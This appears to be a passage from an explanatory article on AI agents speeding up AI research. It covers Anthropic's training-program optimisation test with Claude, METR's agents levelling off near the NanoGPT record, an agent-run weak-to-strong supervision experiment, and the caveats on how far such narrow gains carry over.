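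They expect AI to help most where results are quick and cheap to check. Anthropic's test with the small training program fits this description, because Claude is given the goal in advance and can time every attempt. Claude went from a 3-fold speed-up to a 52-fold one in less than a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. A large gain on a program with much room for improvement doesn't imply similar gains on one that experts have already optimised, and METR's agents levelled off quickly when they started near the NanoGPT record.

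In another Anthropic experiment, agents had more freedom in studying how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between a poor and an ideal result in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

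Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress might still lead to broader gains. For example, an AI system that is good only at improving benchmark scores could discover a training method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples. Broad capability might then rise quickly after a long period in which better algorithms had barely improved it.
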